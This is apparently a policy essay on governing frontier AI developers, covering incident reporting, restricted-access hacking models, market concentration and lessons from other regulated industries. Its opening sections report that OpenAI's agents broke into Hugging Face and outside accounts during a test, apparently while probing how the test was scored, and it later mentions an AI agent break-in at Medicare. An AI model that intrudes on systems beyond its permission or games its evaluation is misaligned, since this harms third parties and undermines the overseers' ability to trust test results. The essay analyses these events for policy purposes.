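OpenAI also let outsiders investigate. The security company CrowdStrike checked its main findings, and two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, studied the agents' behaviour and published their own report. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) differed from OpenAI's account on at least one point, concluding that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test's scoring worked, not to steal the answers. Hiding the answers better would not stop an agent with that aim.

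Victims can check part of what a developer tells them. Axios reported in *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) that Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events from the attack. Services Australia compared its logs with OpenAI's email. OpenAI also revised its public account as it learned more, for instance adding that agents had made limited use of four accounts on outside services. Dubach argues in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that such corrections are not failures as long as the company dates them.

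Outsiders can't check how many other victims there were, or easily confirm that a company has shut a model down. OpenAI reported on 23 July that it had shut down everything involving the model's family, then found another version still running and shut it down on 29 July. OpenAI also says that its agents were over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure in the same test when they ran with ChatGPT's normal instructions and software. The figure is encouraging, but only someone with access to the unreleased models could reproduce it.

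### Would compulsory reports make developers less candid?

People who oppose compulsory reporting worry that companies would look less hard for incidents and write less down if every report could lead to a fine. They also worry that lawyers would edit the reports until nobody could learn from them. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI's outside experts worked in support of its lawyers, but the company still published a long and fairly unflattering account.

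The objection is strongest when outsiders are unlikely to discover the incident. Suppose a break-in carries a fine of $10 million and there is a 20% chance that outsiders discover it. A company that reports it pays $10 million, while one that hides it pays $2 million on average. The extra penalty for concealment would have to exceed $40 million to make hiding the worse choice. If the regulator halved the fine for companies that reported promptly, an extra penalty above $15 million would be enough.

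Aviation deals with this problem by treating accidents and near misses differently. American aircraft operators must notify the National Transportation Safety Board of an accident immediately. For lesser events, pilots, controllers and mechanics can report their own mistakes to a confidential system that NASA has run since 1976. NASA removes the names before it shares the lessons. The Federal Aviation Administration does not use the reports to punish pilots, and it usually waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot filed a report within ten days. These protections do not apply to accidents or crimes.

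An AI law could copy this division by requiring developers to report any intrusion into an outside system and protecting their reports of near misses. Australia already has "limited use" protections, which restrict how the government can use certain voluntary disclosures in enforcement. According to Piper Alderman, a parliamentary committee recommended expanding them for frontier developers, but the government's November announcement did not mention the idea. Such protection should cover only the report, leaving investigators free to use evidence they find elsewhere. If a developer could escape every penalty by confessing, it would have less reason to prevent the next break-in.

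The comparison with aviation has limits. NASA can keep a pilot's identity confidential because there are many thousands of pilots, but there are so few frontier developers that readers could often guess which one had filed a report. Aviation's system also protects individuals, and a promise not to fine OpenAI would not protect an employee who thinks a test should stop and whose manager disagrees. A confidential channel for AI would have to accept reports from employees as well as companies, and protect the jobs of employees who use it.

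## Restricted access, market concentration and defence

A regime that leaves only a few approved firms can affect security, even if it forbids nothing, by changing who can use the best defensive tools, how many organizations depend on the same system, and how hard developers race one another. Some evidence about access to defensive tools already exists, because Anthropic and OpenAI restrict their strongest hacking models to customers they approve.

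### Project Glasswing

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026. The company gave selected organizations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous for public release, so that they could fix their software before attackers had anything similar. IDM's *OpenAI Daybreak Joins AI Cybersecurity Arms Race* reports that the project began with 12 named partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and soon added around 40 operators of critical infrastructure. Anthropic also committed $100 million in usage credits.

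In June Anthropic admitted about 150 more organizations in over 15 countries to Project Glasswing. The main criterion in Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) is that an attack on the organization's software could be catastrophic. For most partners, Anthropic estimates that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Partners must also meet Anthropic's security requirements. The announcement mentions no way to appeal against a refusal.

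Since August, many other customers have been able to get the model's results without using it directly. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that a business customer can have Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, scan its code. The customer receives a list of flaws and suggested fixes but can't ask the model to write an attack. This seems a good compromise for private code. It is riskier for open-source software, because an attacker could submit a public program and receive a list of its flaws unless Anthropic's abuse checks caught the attempt.

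### OpenAI's tiers

OpenAI's equivalent, Daybreak, began in May and now has several levels of access. OpenAI set out these rules at the end of November:

| Access | Who can get it | What it provides |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Any customer | Normal safeguards |
| Daybreak Blue | Approved individuals, companies and governments | Fewer refusals on some models, but normal safeguards on the newest |
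| Daybreak Red | Approved organizations only | Fewer refusals on the newest general models, and a specialized hacking model |
| GPT-6 Cyber | Red organizations with a further approval | OpenAI's strongest hacking model |

OpenAI considers an applicant's identity, intended use, the risks, and whether the applicant could strengthen cybersecurity more widely. Paying for a contract doesn't guarantee access. Individuals must be adults and can't apply for Red. Their eligibility for Blue also depends on identity checks and hardware security keys, small devices that confirm a login.

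For the most sensitive work, Blue is much closer to ordinary access than to Red. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*, OpenAI said in August that its general model completed 1.5% of a set of security requests with normal safeguards and 2.0% with Blue, while the specialized model in Red completed 95%. OpenAI produced these figures itself. The gap would presumably be smaller for routine code reviews.

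### How findings reach everyone else

A Glasswing partner that fixes its own product protects every customer who installs the update, including customers that Anthropic would never have admitted to the project. Anthropic also scans open-source software itself. Outside security firms do most of the checking of what it finds, but they have checked only a minority of the findings. Anthropic privately tells the software's maintainers about a flaw once it is confirmed, or before any check if they have asked for that. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company follows the industry convention of publishing a flaw after 90 days, or about 45 days after a fix appears if that comes first.

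Anthropic also keeps a public ledger of these flaws. Before it can safely describe a flaw, it publishes a hash, a string of characters calculated from the full report. Anyone can later repeat the calculation on the published report to check that Anthropic hasn't altered it. The hash doesn't show that the flaw is real or serious.

At first, confidentiality terms in the partners' agreements limited their freedom to warn outsiders. Tech Brew reported that Representative Josh Gottheimer objected, saying no contract should stop a company from warning others about an urgent risk. By late May, Anthropic had loosened the terms so that partners could share findings with other companies, governments and the public, according to ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws*.

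Software fixes can temporarily endanger organizations that are slow to install them, because attackers can study a fix to find the flaw it corrects. The research firm Gartner has warned, according to ITPro, that the time between a fix and an attack based on it has fallen sharply. If Glasswing produces fixes faster, a hospital that updates its software twice a year may therefore be in more danger for some months.

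### What the programmes have found and fixed

Anthropic said in May that its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their software within about a month. Outsiders can't check most of this total, although Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, says it fixed 271 flaws in one release after testing Mythos.

The open-source results are easier to check. By May, 1,752 of the 6,202 flaws that Mythos rated as serious had been assessed, mostly by outside firms. The assessors found that 90.6% of the 1,752 were real and 62.4% were serious. The outside firms work with Anthropic, but their findings are better evidence than the model's own ratings. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compares flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them as serious, compared with 51.3% for the maintainers.

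Few of the open-source flaws have recorded fixes. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that Anthropic had counted 37,966 findings by 2 November, but its ledger listed only 7,349 and marked 217 as fixed. In the previous two months, the ledger had gained 4,613 findings and 15 fixes. VulnCheck, where Garrity works, sells information about software flaws.

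Dividing 217 by 37,966 gives a success rate of 0.6%, which is too harsh because the larger number counts every possible flaw Claude suggested, before anyone checked it (Anthropic, *About this dashboard*, 2026). A fairer denominator is the number of findings that Anthropic had reported and not later withdrawn or marked as duplicates. Figures in Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) imply about 5,100 of these, of which 4% were fixed. Even this is probably too low, because the ledger seems to miss some fixes. In September it showed 202, when Anthropic claimed 421 on its own summary page. The ledger also leaves out code that partners own.

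Still, 15 recorded fixes in two months is very few. Anthropic said in May that a serious flaw took two weeks to fix on average, but that average presumably leaves out flaws that nobody has fixed. Too few people are available to check reports and write fixes, as Anthropic acknowledges.

VulnCheck also argues that the danger looks exaggerated, since attackers have used only two of the 442 catalogued flaws it traces to Anthropic. This is weak evidence, because attackers would also have used few of the flaws if defenders had fixed them in time, which was the project's purpose.

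OpenAI's results are newer. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber With 'Critical' Cybersecurity Rating*, OpenAI said in November that the model had found 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox, which Mozilla classified as high severity, and had helped write working attacks on 948 flaws in Linux, the operating system behind much of the internet. NDTV reports that Mozilla had begun releasing fixes, but The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026) repeats a claim that the owners had patched everything.

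### Who benefits and who is left out

Restricted access helps most if defenders get a long head start. Anthropic's lead over OpenAI was short, as OpenAI launched Daybreak about five weeks after Glasswing. IDM reports that the two companies' models performed almost equally in AISI's tests. On the hardest short tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 averaged 71.4% and Anthropic's Mythos Preview 68.6%, a difference within the margin of error. Defenders' lead over attackers has probably lasted longer, because both companies keep safeguards on the models they sell to the public and open-weight models remain some months behind.

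Exclusion matters less to a shop that uses Google's browser than to a small company that makes a competing browser. The shop gets Google's fixes automatically, while the small company has to find flaws in its own browser with a weaker tool and may lose customers if that browser becomes known as less secure. The wider access since August reduces this disadvantage, at least for companies that can afford the product. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* also commits $1 billion to subsidized access, training and support for essential services, and Anthropic has offered $35 million in credits for open-source security.

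Another difficulty for foreign governments is that Washington can overrule the developer. According to RUSI, June's export controls on Anthropic's models were aimed only at foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, but the company suspended access for all customers because it couldn't easily separate foreign nationals from the rest. An allied government that had built its defences around the model would have suddenly lost access to it. RUSI accepts that there are good reasons for tiered access, but objects that nobody has agreed on public criteria for it or a way to challenge a decision.

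Independent researchers may have the strongest complaint. The Vanguard USA, citing TechCrunch, reports that some of them think Blue's limits put them at a disadvantage against attackers, who can use open-weight models with the safeguards removed. Since individuals can't apply for Red, a skilled researcher without an employer has less access than a mediocre team at an approved company. This rule is reasonable if OpenAI finds companies easier to hold responsible, but it will leave some flaws unfound.

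Some people doubt that safety was the reason for the restrictions. Lee's *Anthropic’s Capacity Pinch Cracks the Door for OpenAI* describes a suspicion that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve more customers, which the company denies. The Decoder's *Anthropic scales Project Glasswing to 150 partners across 15 countries* adds that Anthropic sells protection against the threat it publicizes. The danger could be real even if Anthropic had both motives.

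### Does Glasswing break antitrust law?

Soon after the launch, Madhavi Singh argued in ProMarket that Glasswing might violate Section 1 of the Sherman Act. Her first main argument is that dozens of powerful companies are privately sharing technical information and best practices, which could lead them to behave alike in the market. Her second is that a group that denies outsiders an important tool could be carrying out a boycott, and courts treat some boycotts as illegal whatever their benefits. For example, she notes that CrowdStrike can use Mythos while smaller security firms can't.

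The boycott argument would be strong if CrowdStrike and Anthropic had agreed to keep a smaller rival out. But Anthropic appears to choose the partners itself, and Singh doesn't show that they have any say. A company that chooses its own customers usually hasn't agreed with anyone else about which ones to turn down. Her argument about information is weaker than it was in April because partners are now allowed to tell outsiders what they find, though it would still apply if they discussed prices or product plans.

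Her remedy is sensible even if Glasswing is legal. She wants the companies to ask the Justice Department for an advance review, known as a business review letter. The letter could limit how long the partners' exclusive access lasts and confine their discussions to security. It could also require them to use the model only to protect their systems, not to improve the products they sell. The department issued several of these letters quickly during the COVID-19 pandemic, when medical suppliers wanted to cooperate. A letter doesn't rule out a later lawsuit, but it makes one much less likely.

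### What outside scrutiny adds and costs

The benefit of letting one more person examine a system shrinks as the group grows. Suppose each independent tester has a 20% chance of finding a dangerous flaw in a model's safeguards and a 1% chance of leaking something that helps attackers. Five testers would have a 67% chance of finding the flaw and about a 5% chance of a leak. A twentieth tester would raise the chance of finding it by only 0.3 percentage points and the chance of a leak by 0.8. These invented figures suggest that a developer should admit several outsiders with different methods, but that admitting everybody could do harm.

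Outside scrutiny of Glasswing has been useful. Outsiders noticed that Claude overrated the severity of flaws and that Anthropic's totals were inconsistent. Garrity also questioned why Anthropic's "true positive rate" rose to 94.2% while duplicates increased. This was possible because Anthropic counts duplicates as true positives, but a reader who saw only the percentage could easily think Claude had found more separate flaws than it had.

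Anthropic still withholds much of the detail. Bruce Schneier, a security expert, complains in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that the company "just says 'trust us'". Some secrecy protects users until a fix is ready, but that doesn't explain why Anthropic can't publish consistent totals.

Checking vulnerability reports also takes up maintainers' time. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, a data-transfer program used in an enormous number of devices, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Poireault writes that 19 of the first 34 Stenberg assessed were not vulnerabilities and six were minor. If each report took two hours to check, the 19 wrong ones would have taken 38 hours, about a week's work. Maintainers who ask for unchecked reports get warnings sooner but have to do all the checking themselves.

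Evaluators who test the models themselves need deeper access than curl's maintainers do. RUSI argues that evaluators will need more access as models become more sophisticated, but the European Union's code of practice calls for "appropriate access" without defining it. A developer can therefore claim to welcome outside testing while giving evaluators too little access to find anything.

### One flaw that reaches everyone

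Market concentration can also make many computers' defences fail at once. The best-known version of this argument is in *CyberInsecurity* (2003), a report about Microsoft by Dan Geer, Schneier and five other security experts. Most of the world's computers ran Windows, so a single worm could infect most of them at once. The experts also argued that Microsoft tied its products closely together to keep customers, which made the software more complex and harder to secure. They wanted governments to treat competition policy as part of security policy. A trade group whose members included Microsoft's competitors published the report, but that doesn't affect whether the argument is sound.

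Suppose 1,000 hospitals rely on AI systems to defend their networks, and each system has a 10% chance per year of a flaw that lets attackers into every hospital using it. Compare one system used by all the hospitals with five systems used by 200 hospitals each, assuming the flaws occur independently:

| | One system | Five systems |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of hospitals hit per year | 100 | 100 |
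| Chance that at least one hospital is hit | 10% | 41% |
| Chance that at least 600 are hit | 10% | 0.9% |
| Chance that all 1,000 are hit | 10% | 0.001% |

Diversity replaces rare disasters with more frequent small failures, without reducing the average damage. This is usually a good trade because if 200 of 1,000 hospitals close, the other 800 can take their patients, but nobody can help if all 1,000 close.

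This works only if the five systems are different. If half of each system's risk came from a component they all shared, the chance of losing every hospital would be at least 5%. AI models from different developers may share a lot, including training data, methods and open-source software.

After Mozilla had fixed the 271 flaws that Mythos found in Firefox, GPT-6 Cyber found 81 more that Mozilla considered severe. This suggests that testing with a second model may help, but it doesn't prove that the two models miss different flaws, because GPT-6 Cyber is newer and Firefox had changed in the meantime. Still, a company that can afford both should probably use both, as IDM says Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks do.

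### Why a few large firms might be safer

A large developer can spread the costs of security and licensing over more customers than a small one can. It can also hire specialists that a small developer would rarely need. A market with fewer companies is also easier to supervise, since a regulator with 50 inspectors could send ten to each of five companies but only one to each of 50.

In the hospital example, suppose the single large developer spends enough to cut its yearly risk from 10% to 2%, while the five smaller ones stay at 10%. The average number of hospitals hit each year falls from 100 to 20. But the chance that at least 600 are hit in one year is 2%, more than twice as high as with five systems. If we care mainly about losses that large, the single developer is the safer option only if it cuts its risk below 0.9%.

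The reply also assumes that large developers spend as much on security as they can afford. A company whose customers can't leave has less reason to spend that much, and attackers have more reason to target a system that gives access to 1,000 hospitals than one that gives access to 200. OpenAI was among the richest AI companies when its agents broke into Hugging Face. Since concentration makes good security affordable but not necessarily likely, the case for having few firms depends on a supervisor that requires them to provide it.

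### Would fewer competitors race less?

Another argument for having few developers is that they would feel less pressure to cut corners. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016) examined this with a mathematical model in which several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI.

Each team has a skill level, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest value of skill minus safety wins. A disaster then follows with probability 1 − s, where s is the winner's safety level. If there is a disaster, every team gets 0. Otherwise, the winner gets 1 and each other team gets 1 − e, where e measures how much the teams dislike losing to one another. When μ is high, skill matters more than cutting corners.

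If the teams know nobody's skill, including their own, each of *n* teams does best by choosing:

s = μ / (n × e), or 1 if that is larger than 1

To see why, take μ = 1 and e = 1, so that losing is as bad as a disaster. Cutting s by 0.01 raises a team's chance of winning by about one percentage point, and a win is worth s on average, so the team gains 0.01 × s. The cut also makes a win worth 0.01 less, but the team wins only one time in *n*, so it loses 0.01/*n* on average. The gain and the loss balance when s = 1/*n*. With more teams, each is less likely to win, so it has less to lose by being reckless.

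| Chance of disaster (μ = 1) | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Losing is as bad as disaster (e = 1) | 50% | 80% |
| Losing is half as bad (e = 0.5) | 0% | 60% |

Reducing hostility can therefore help as much as reducing the number of teams. In the model, teams also take more risks when they know one another's progress. If two teams with e = 1 can see each other's skill, the average chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67%, because the leader cuts safety far enough that the other team can't catch up. OpenAI has proposed publishing progress figures, but this result is a reason for caution unless the companies have also agreed to slow down.

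The model assumes a single race with one winner, whereas real developers release new systems every few months and can learn from small accidents. It also assumes that safety always slows a team down, but a developer that protects its weights may keep its lead for longer. Slowing down is the only drawback of safety in the model, so a team without competitors chooses perfect safety. A real cartel would have to pay for testing, and with no competitor to take its customers, it could save money by testing less. It would also have fewer rivals with the skill and motive to expose its mistakes.

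A minimum safety standard could reduce the risk of disaster without limiting the number of teams. If a regulator could enforce s = 0.6 on all five teams in the top row, the chance of disaster would fall from 80% to 40%, compared with 50% for two unregulated teams.

Competitors outside the agreement threaten both a standard and a cartel, but how seriously depends on what they believe. Suppose only one of two teams has to meet the standard of 0.6, again with μ = 1 and e = 1. By the model's logic, the outsider would choose about 0.56, because it also fears a disaster and doesn't need to take large risks to keep up with a careful rival. An outsider that didn't believe in the danger would choose 0 and win 92% of the time, and in the model its winning always leads to disaster.

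## The safety record of self-regulation and licensing in other industries

Other industries have tried most of the arrangements now proposed for AI. The five cases below range from a trade association with almost no power over its members to a government restriction that companies opposed for years.

| Case | Who wrote the rules | Who enforced them | What was measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| American nuclear power | The operators' own institute, alongside federal rules | The institute through peer pressure, and a federal regulator by law | Emergency shutdowns and inspection grades |
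| American chemicals | A trade association | Almost nobody at first, then outside certifiers | Toxic emissions and accidents |
| Web certificates | Browser makers and certificate companies | Browser makers | Wrongly issued certificates |
| The Boeing 737 MAX | A federal regulator | The regulator, largely through Boeing's own employees | Two crashes and the approval process before them |
| Encryption exports | The US government | The US government | Websites still accepting weakened encryption |

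### Nuclear power

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. American reactor operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) later that year. A panel set up by President Carter had recommended it, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010).

INPO writes standards for running a plant and sends a team to inspect each one about every two years. The team includes staff from other operators, who have a good idea of where problems are likely. INPO then grades the plant, and the industry's chief executives hear one another's grades at a private meeting. A bad grade can also raise a plant's insurance premiums, because the industry's mutual insurer uses INPO's inspections when it sets them, as *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) explains.

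Operators accept this because another serious accident could turn the public against every reactor in the country. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors and can close them, gives much the same reason for their support of INPO in its *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report*. INPO doesn't replace the NRC, and sometimes calls on it. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that INPO twice shared its assessment of a plant with the NRC, which ordered a shutdown in one of these cases.

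The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows how much INPO needed the regulator. INPO criticized the plant's management for years with little effect. In 1987 the NRC closed the plant after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. The top executives left the following year, after INPO wrote a scathing letter to the company's board.

In *Hostages of Each Other*, Rees calls the industry's self-regulation a surprising success. Automatic shutdowns did fall, from about seven a year at a typical American reactor in the early 1980s to zero by 2010. But it is hard to say how much of this decline INPO caused. Rees relied on well over a hundred interviews, which are good evidence of how INPO worked but weaker evidence of what would have happened without it. Every operator joined at about the same time, so there are no non-members to compare them with. The NRC also tightened its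 own rules after the accident, and operators earned more when their reactors stayed on.

Even together, the two bodies missed some problems. Project on Government Oversight's *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996) accused the NRC of favouring the industry and leaving some high-priority safety issues unresolved for nearly 20 years. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten most of the way through the reactor's steel lid. The NRC had wanted an earlier inspection but agreed to let the company wait.

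*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) calls nuclear energy the most direct parallel to frontier AI among the industries it examines, because an accident in either could be catastrophic. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds that researchers who draw on nuclear safety rules are generally optimistic about adapting them. I am less optimistic about copying the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the US nuclear industry's self-regulator, mainly because nuclear operators hardly competed with one another. Most sold electricity at regulated prices to customers who couldn't go elsewhere, so they could teach one another how to avoid shutdowns without losing business. If OpenAI taught Google how to train a model more reliably, it might lose customers. INPO also keeps its reports confidential, which helps operators to be frank, but doing the same in AI would leave other potential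 victims of an AI agent without a warning.

The offshore oil industry considered a similar body after the Deepwater Horizon disaster of 2010. Bill Reilly, who co-chaired the official inquiry, said it would have to supplement strong federal regulation. The inquiry's chapter on the industry, *Changing Business as Usual*, concluded that oil companies would not reduce the risk of accidents enough without effective government oversight, and that oversight alone would not be enough.

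### Chemicals

The chemical industry tried self-regulation with much less backing. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. The Chemical Manufacturers Association responded in 1989 with a programme called Responsible Care, which all its members had to adopt.

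Responsible Care had ten principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices between them. The codes specified practices but not the results companies had to achieve. As King and Lenox point out, a company could meet the requirement for "ongoing reduction" of waste by phasing out a dangerous solvent or by using less paper in its offices. Companies graded their own progress. One of the association's board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and by 2000 it had expelled no company for falling short.

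King and Lenox tested whether the programme reduced pollution. They used the emissions that factories must report to the federal government, covering 3,606 factories owned by about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of a more poisonous chemical counted for more. They then estimated how much a factory of a given size and type would normally emit each year, and compared that with its actual emissions. A factory that emitted 70 units one year and 60 the next, when similar factories normally emitted 50 in both years, had improved relative to its industry.

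Members of Responsible Care were dirtier than comparable companies when the programme began, and they improved more slowly afterwards. The slower improvement is less certain than people who cite the study often suggest, because it was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox allowed for permanent differences between companies, such as unusually old equipment. That method estimates the programme's effect only from companies that joined or left, and there were few of them, since membership grew only from 130 to 160 in six years. The study therefore gives good reason to doubt that Responsible Care made members improve faster, but only weak evidence that it slowed them down.

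The industry's total toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period. Anyone who looked only at the total could easily have credited Responsible Care with the decline.

Companies chose whether to join, which makes it hard to compare members with non-members. A company that finds it hard to cut pollution may join because it needs the good publicity. Economists call this adverse selection, and *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) lists it, along with free riding, among the main obstacles to self-regulation. *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, by Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, tries to correct for it by using factors that made a company more likely to join but had no direct effect on the factory being studied. For example, local pressure on a Dow factory in New Jersey might persuade Dow to join, but it wouldn't by itself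 change what a Dow factory in Louisiana emits. An early draft found no significant effect on average, though some versions of the analysis showed members polluting 7% to 9% more for their size. The version published in 2013 estimated that membership raised a factory's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%. Such a large change suggests that the figure depends heavily on the method, but neither the draft nor the published version found that the programme reduced pollution.

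The same researchers found the opposite for accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year per 100 factories, a 69% reduction. A second method, which matched members with similar non-members, put the reduction at only 0.66 accidents per 100 factories.

A programme may reduce accidents but not pollution because an explosion destroys the company's own factory and injures its own workers, while the people who breathe its emissions mostly live elsewhere. A company therefore has its own reasons to follow good advice about explosions. If this is right, an AI industry body should do better at preventing the theft of model weights, which seriously harms the developer, than at preventing AI agents from breaking into other people's computers.

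Responsible Care later added the outside checks that its critics had asked for. Other companies began visiting members in 1996, but they didn't check whether members had broken the rules. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014) reports that from 2005 every member had to obtain a certificate from an independent auditor and renew it every three years.

Certification seems to have made little difference. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, compared members with non-members at 821 factories between 1996 and 2010 and found no discernible effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 factories over the same years. These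 results don't prove that the effect was zero, and members may already have made the easy safety improvements. But the auditors were certifying management systems, so a company with excellent procedures for setting targets could have been certified even if its targets were low. AI auditors could make the same mistake if they checked whether a developer had followed its safety framework but not whether the framework was any good.

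Responsible Care did succeed in one respect. Barnett and King's *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* found that one company's accident did less harm to other chemical companies after the programme began. Members could get this benefit without polluting less.

The chemical industry was unusually easy to study. Factories had to report their emissions whether or not they joined the programme, so outsiders could check what it achieved. The comparison with AI fails on this point because there is no similar public record of attacks and near misses involving AI agents.

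### Web certificates

When someone visits a bank's website, the browser checks that the site belongs to the bank. It does this using a certificate, a digital document in which a company called a certificate authority vouches for the site's identity. Each browser has a list of authorities whose certificates it accepts. If the browser's maker removes an authority from the list, visitors to the websites of that authority's customers see a security warning, and the customers soon buy certificates from another authority.

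Certificate authorities and browser makers write common rules together in an industry group, the CA/Browser Forum. Each browser maker also sets its own conditions for staying on its list of trusted authorities. So the enforcers are private companies other than the ones being regulated.

In July 2011 a hacker used the systems of DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority that had passed its outside audits, to create more than 500 false certificates. One of these made it possible to impersonate Google and read the email of people in Iran. About 300,000 internet addresses were exposed. DigiNotar discovered the break-in that month but told neither the public nor the browser makers. An Iranian user reported a warning from Google's Chrome browser at the end of August, and within days the main browser makers stopped trusting DigiNotar. DigiNotar was bankrupt by the end of September.

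Symantec was much harder to remove, because in 2015 it had issued more than 30% of the valid certificates on the web. That year Google caught it issuing test certificates for Google's own sites without permission. After further problems in 2017, Google alleged that Symantec had failed to properly supervise the issuing of at least 30,000 certificates. Symantec said only 127 were at fault. Google still announced that Chrome would gradually stop trusting Symantec's existing certificates, and completed the change in October 2018. Other browser makers took similar action, and Symantec sold the business. Because Symantec was so large, it got more than a year to move its customers, which DigiNotar did not, but browsers still removed it.

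Browser makers could be strict because they don't earn money when a certificate authority sells another certificate, and users blame the browser if a criminal reads their email. Enforcement was also easy, since it took only a software update. And mistakes became easier to catch after Google promoted public logs of new certificates, which anyone can search for ones that shouldn't exist.

However, these enforcers had interests of their own. Google had just started its own certificate authority when it acted against Symantec, another company in that business. I don't think this explains the decision, since Symantec's errors were public and other browser makers agreed. But Google's motives would have been harder to judge if the process had been less open.

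AI has no close equivalent. Cloud companies could refuse to rent computers to a careless developer, but Google makes its own models, and Amazon and Microsoft have invested heavily in Anthropic and OpenAI. Nvidia sells more chips when developers train more models. Large customers such as banks have better incentives, though a bank cares mostly about its own safety and might never hear that an AI agent broke into someone else's website.

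Insurers may be the best candidates to regulate AI developers. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* argues that an insurer cares only about reducing the claims it pays, and doesn't mind which of its customers outcompetes the others. An insurer could charge a careless developer more or refuse to cover it. But this works only for harms that developers have to pay for, and a developer that can operate without insurance can ignore the insurer.

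More fundamentally, a model works without anyone's approval, unlike a certificate, which is useless unless browsers recognize it. Companies that protect websites could agree to block agents from a developer with a bad record. This would hinder agents that identify themselves accurately, but it would do little to stop an agent that hides its origin or an open-weight model that someone has already downloaded.

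### The Boeing 737 MAX

Amodei's model for AI licensing is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can ground unsafe aircraft. But the FAA has long let manufacturers' employees do much of the checking on its behalf. About 1,500 Boeing employees had this role, and an FAA office with a few dozen staff supervised them.

Boeing added software to its 737 MAX, called MCAS, that pushed the aircraft's nose down if a sensor showed it climbing too steeply. The software relied on one sensor at a time. In October 2018 and March 2019, false readings caused it to force the nose down repeatedly, and two aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

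The Transportation Department's inspector general found in 2020 that the FAA had at first delegated 28 of the aircraft's 87 certification plans to Boeing's employees. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91, including the plan that covered MCAS. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of aviation regulators from several countries, found in 2019 that the FAA had not known enough about MCAS to judge it properly. Boeing had made the software considerably more powerful during development, and the FAA officials who agreed to leave it out of the pilots' manual didn't know about the change.

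The Boeing employees who did the FAA's checking also had a conflict of interest. In a 2016 internal survey cited in the House Transportation Committee's final report in 2020, 39% of them said they felt undue pressure. Offshore drilling had a similar problem. *Changing Business as Usual* reports that 46% of crew members surveyed a few weeks before the Deepwater Horizon exploded thought some of their colleagues feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations.

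Not everything that went wrong with the MAX can be blamed on delegation. After the first crash, the FAA let it keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix, even though the agency's own analysts estimated that without one the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. Fatal airline accidents had also become much rarer over the decades in which the FAA relied on company employees. The inquiries studied an aircraft that had crashed, so they can explain this failure but can't be used to estimate how often delegation fails.

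An AI regulator would also be tempted to delegate, and both Hassabis's plan and Thomas's already rely on developers' own staff. The 737 MAX case suggests that the regulator should at least choose for itself which parts to check, and check again when the developer makes a model more capable.

Aviation accidents are easier to detect and investigate than AI security failures. Nobody can hide an airliner crash, and investigators usually recover detailed recordings of what happened. A break-in by an AI agent can go unnoticed for weeks, as the one at Medicare did, so an AI regulator that delegated badly might not find out for a long time. However, a developer can withdraw a hosted model in minutes, whereas grounding the 737 MAX left hundreds of aircraft idle for well over a year.

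### Encryption

Government interests, like company influence, can make products less secure. In the 1990s the American government stopped software companies from selling strong encryption abroad because it wanted its intelligence agencies to be able to read foreign messages. Companies generally had to weaken their products to export them.

Weakening usually meant shortening the key, the secret number that unlocks a message. Many exported products could use only 40-bit keys, of which there are about 1.1 trillion. A computer that tries a million keys a second would test them all in less than 13 days. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so testing all the 128-bit keys that Americans could use within the United States would take about 3 × 10^26 times as long. The export rules also set a 512-bit limit on a different kind of key, which is used to set up a secure connection.

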